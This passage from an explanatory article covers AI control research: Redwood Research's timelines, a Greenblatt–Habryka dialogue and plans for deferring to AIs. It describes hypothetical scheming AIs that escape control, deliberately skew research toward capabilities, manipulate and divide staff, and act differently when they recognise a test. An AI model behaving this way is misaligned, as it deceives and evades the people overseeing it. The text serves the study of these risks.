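Redwood Research illustrates this with an example in which set-up takes three months and AI then speeds up 30 years of research thirtyfold, for a total of 15 months. Making the AI twice as fast would save only another six months, so Redwood sees little need to rush to much more powerful systems. But it also warns that a developer going as fast as possible might have an uncontrollable AI less than a year after a transformatively useful one. Several talks at *ControlConf 2026* used a deliberately early forecast with a similar gap, in which AI automates coding by mid-2028 and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. Even with Redwood's illustrative numbers, the work would take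 longer than a year, so the plan requires developers to slow down. Redwood hopes the leading developers will be one to three years ahead of everyone else and will use that lead to delay.

In his dialogue with Greenblatt, Habryka argues that companies will use controlled AIs mainly to make AI more capable, which would bring the limit of control closer. Control researchers also have an incentive to want stronger models, since these give better results. Greenblatt agrees that this could make control research harmful on balance, but replies that safeguards against escape don't obviously speed up capability research. He adds that scheming AIs, if nobody controlled them, might deliberately advance capability research faster than safety research.

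Habryka also worries that working with hostile AIs every day would harm people, because the AIs would have a reason to confuse them and set them against one another. Greenblatt takes this seriously but thinks AIs would find it hard to do consistently without being detected. He imagines a company planting manipulative messages in about 1% of its employees' conversations with AI to check whether the employees report them.

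### Handing over to AIs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses what could happen once control is no longer feasible. Deferring to AIs means letting them do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. With partial deference, a company might leave some hard-to-check research to AIs while people still set the strategy and monitors still guard against the less cunning kinds of misalignment. With full deference, people rely on the AIs for everything and would be in trouble if those AIs turned out to be malicious.

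Redwood thinks it safest to defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy. Smarter AIs would be harder to align and check, and there would be little reason to wait for them, since AIs no smarter than top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. The AIs that people defer to would also have to do good work on open-ended problems where people can't judge the result, and Wentworth expects AIs to get that kind of work wrong.

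The AIs would not have to be perfect at the start. Redwood hopes that sufficiently aligned and wise AIs would make the next generation more aligned and wiser, and would remain answerable to people, who would still make the decisions about humanity's long-term future. Each step would take extra work, and Redwood's estimates range from almost none to ten times the work of making the AIs more capable. It tentatively thinks that, with a good start, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had even a month's lead over outside dangers. Even so, it says that rushing to defer to AIs would pose huge risks, and it would much prefer developers to gain more time for safety work.

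The 90% figure applies only after a good start, and Redwood mostly assumes that someone has separately made sure the first AIs aren't schemers and aren't behaving differently because they recognise a test. Control researchers don't have to establish this because they assume the model is malicious, but operators who defer to AIs must establish it before the handover, using tests that a malicious AI would have a strong incentive to pass.
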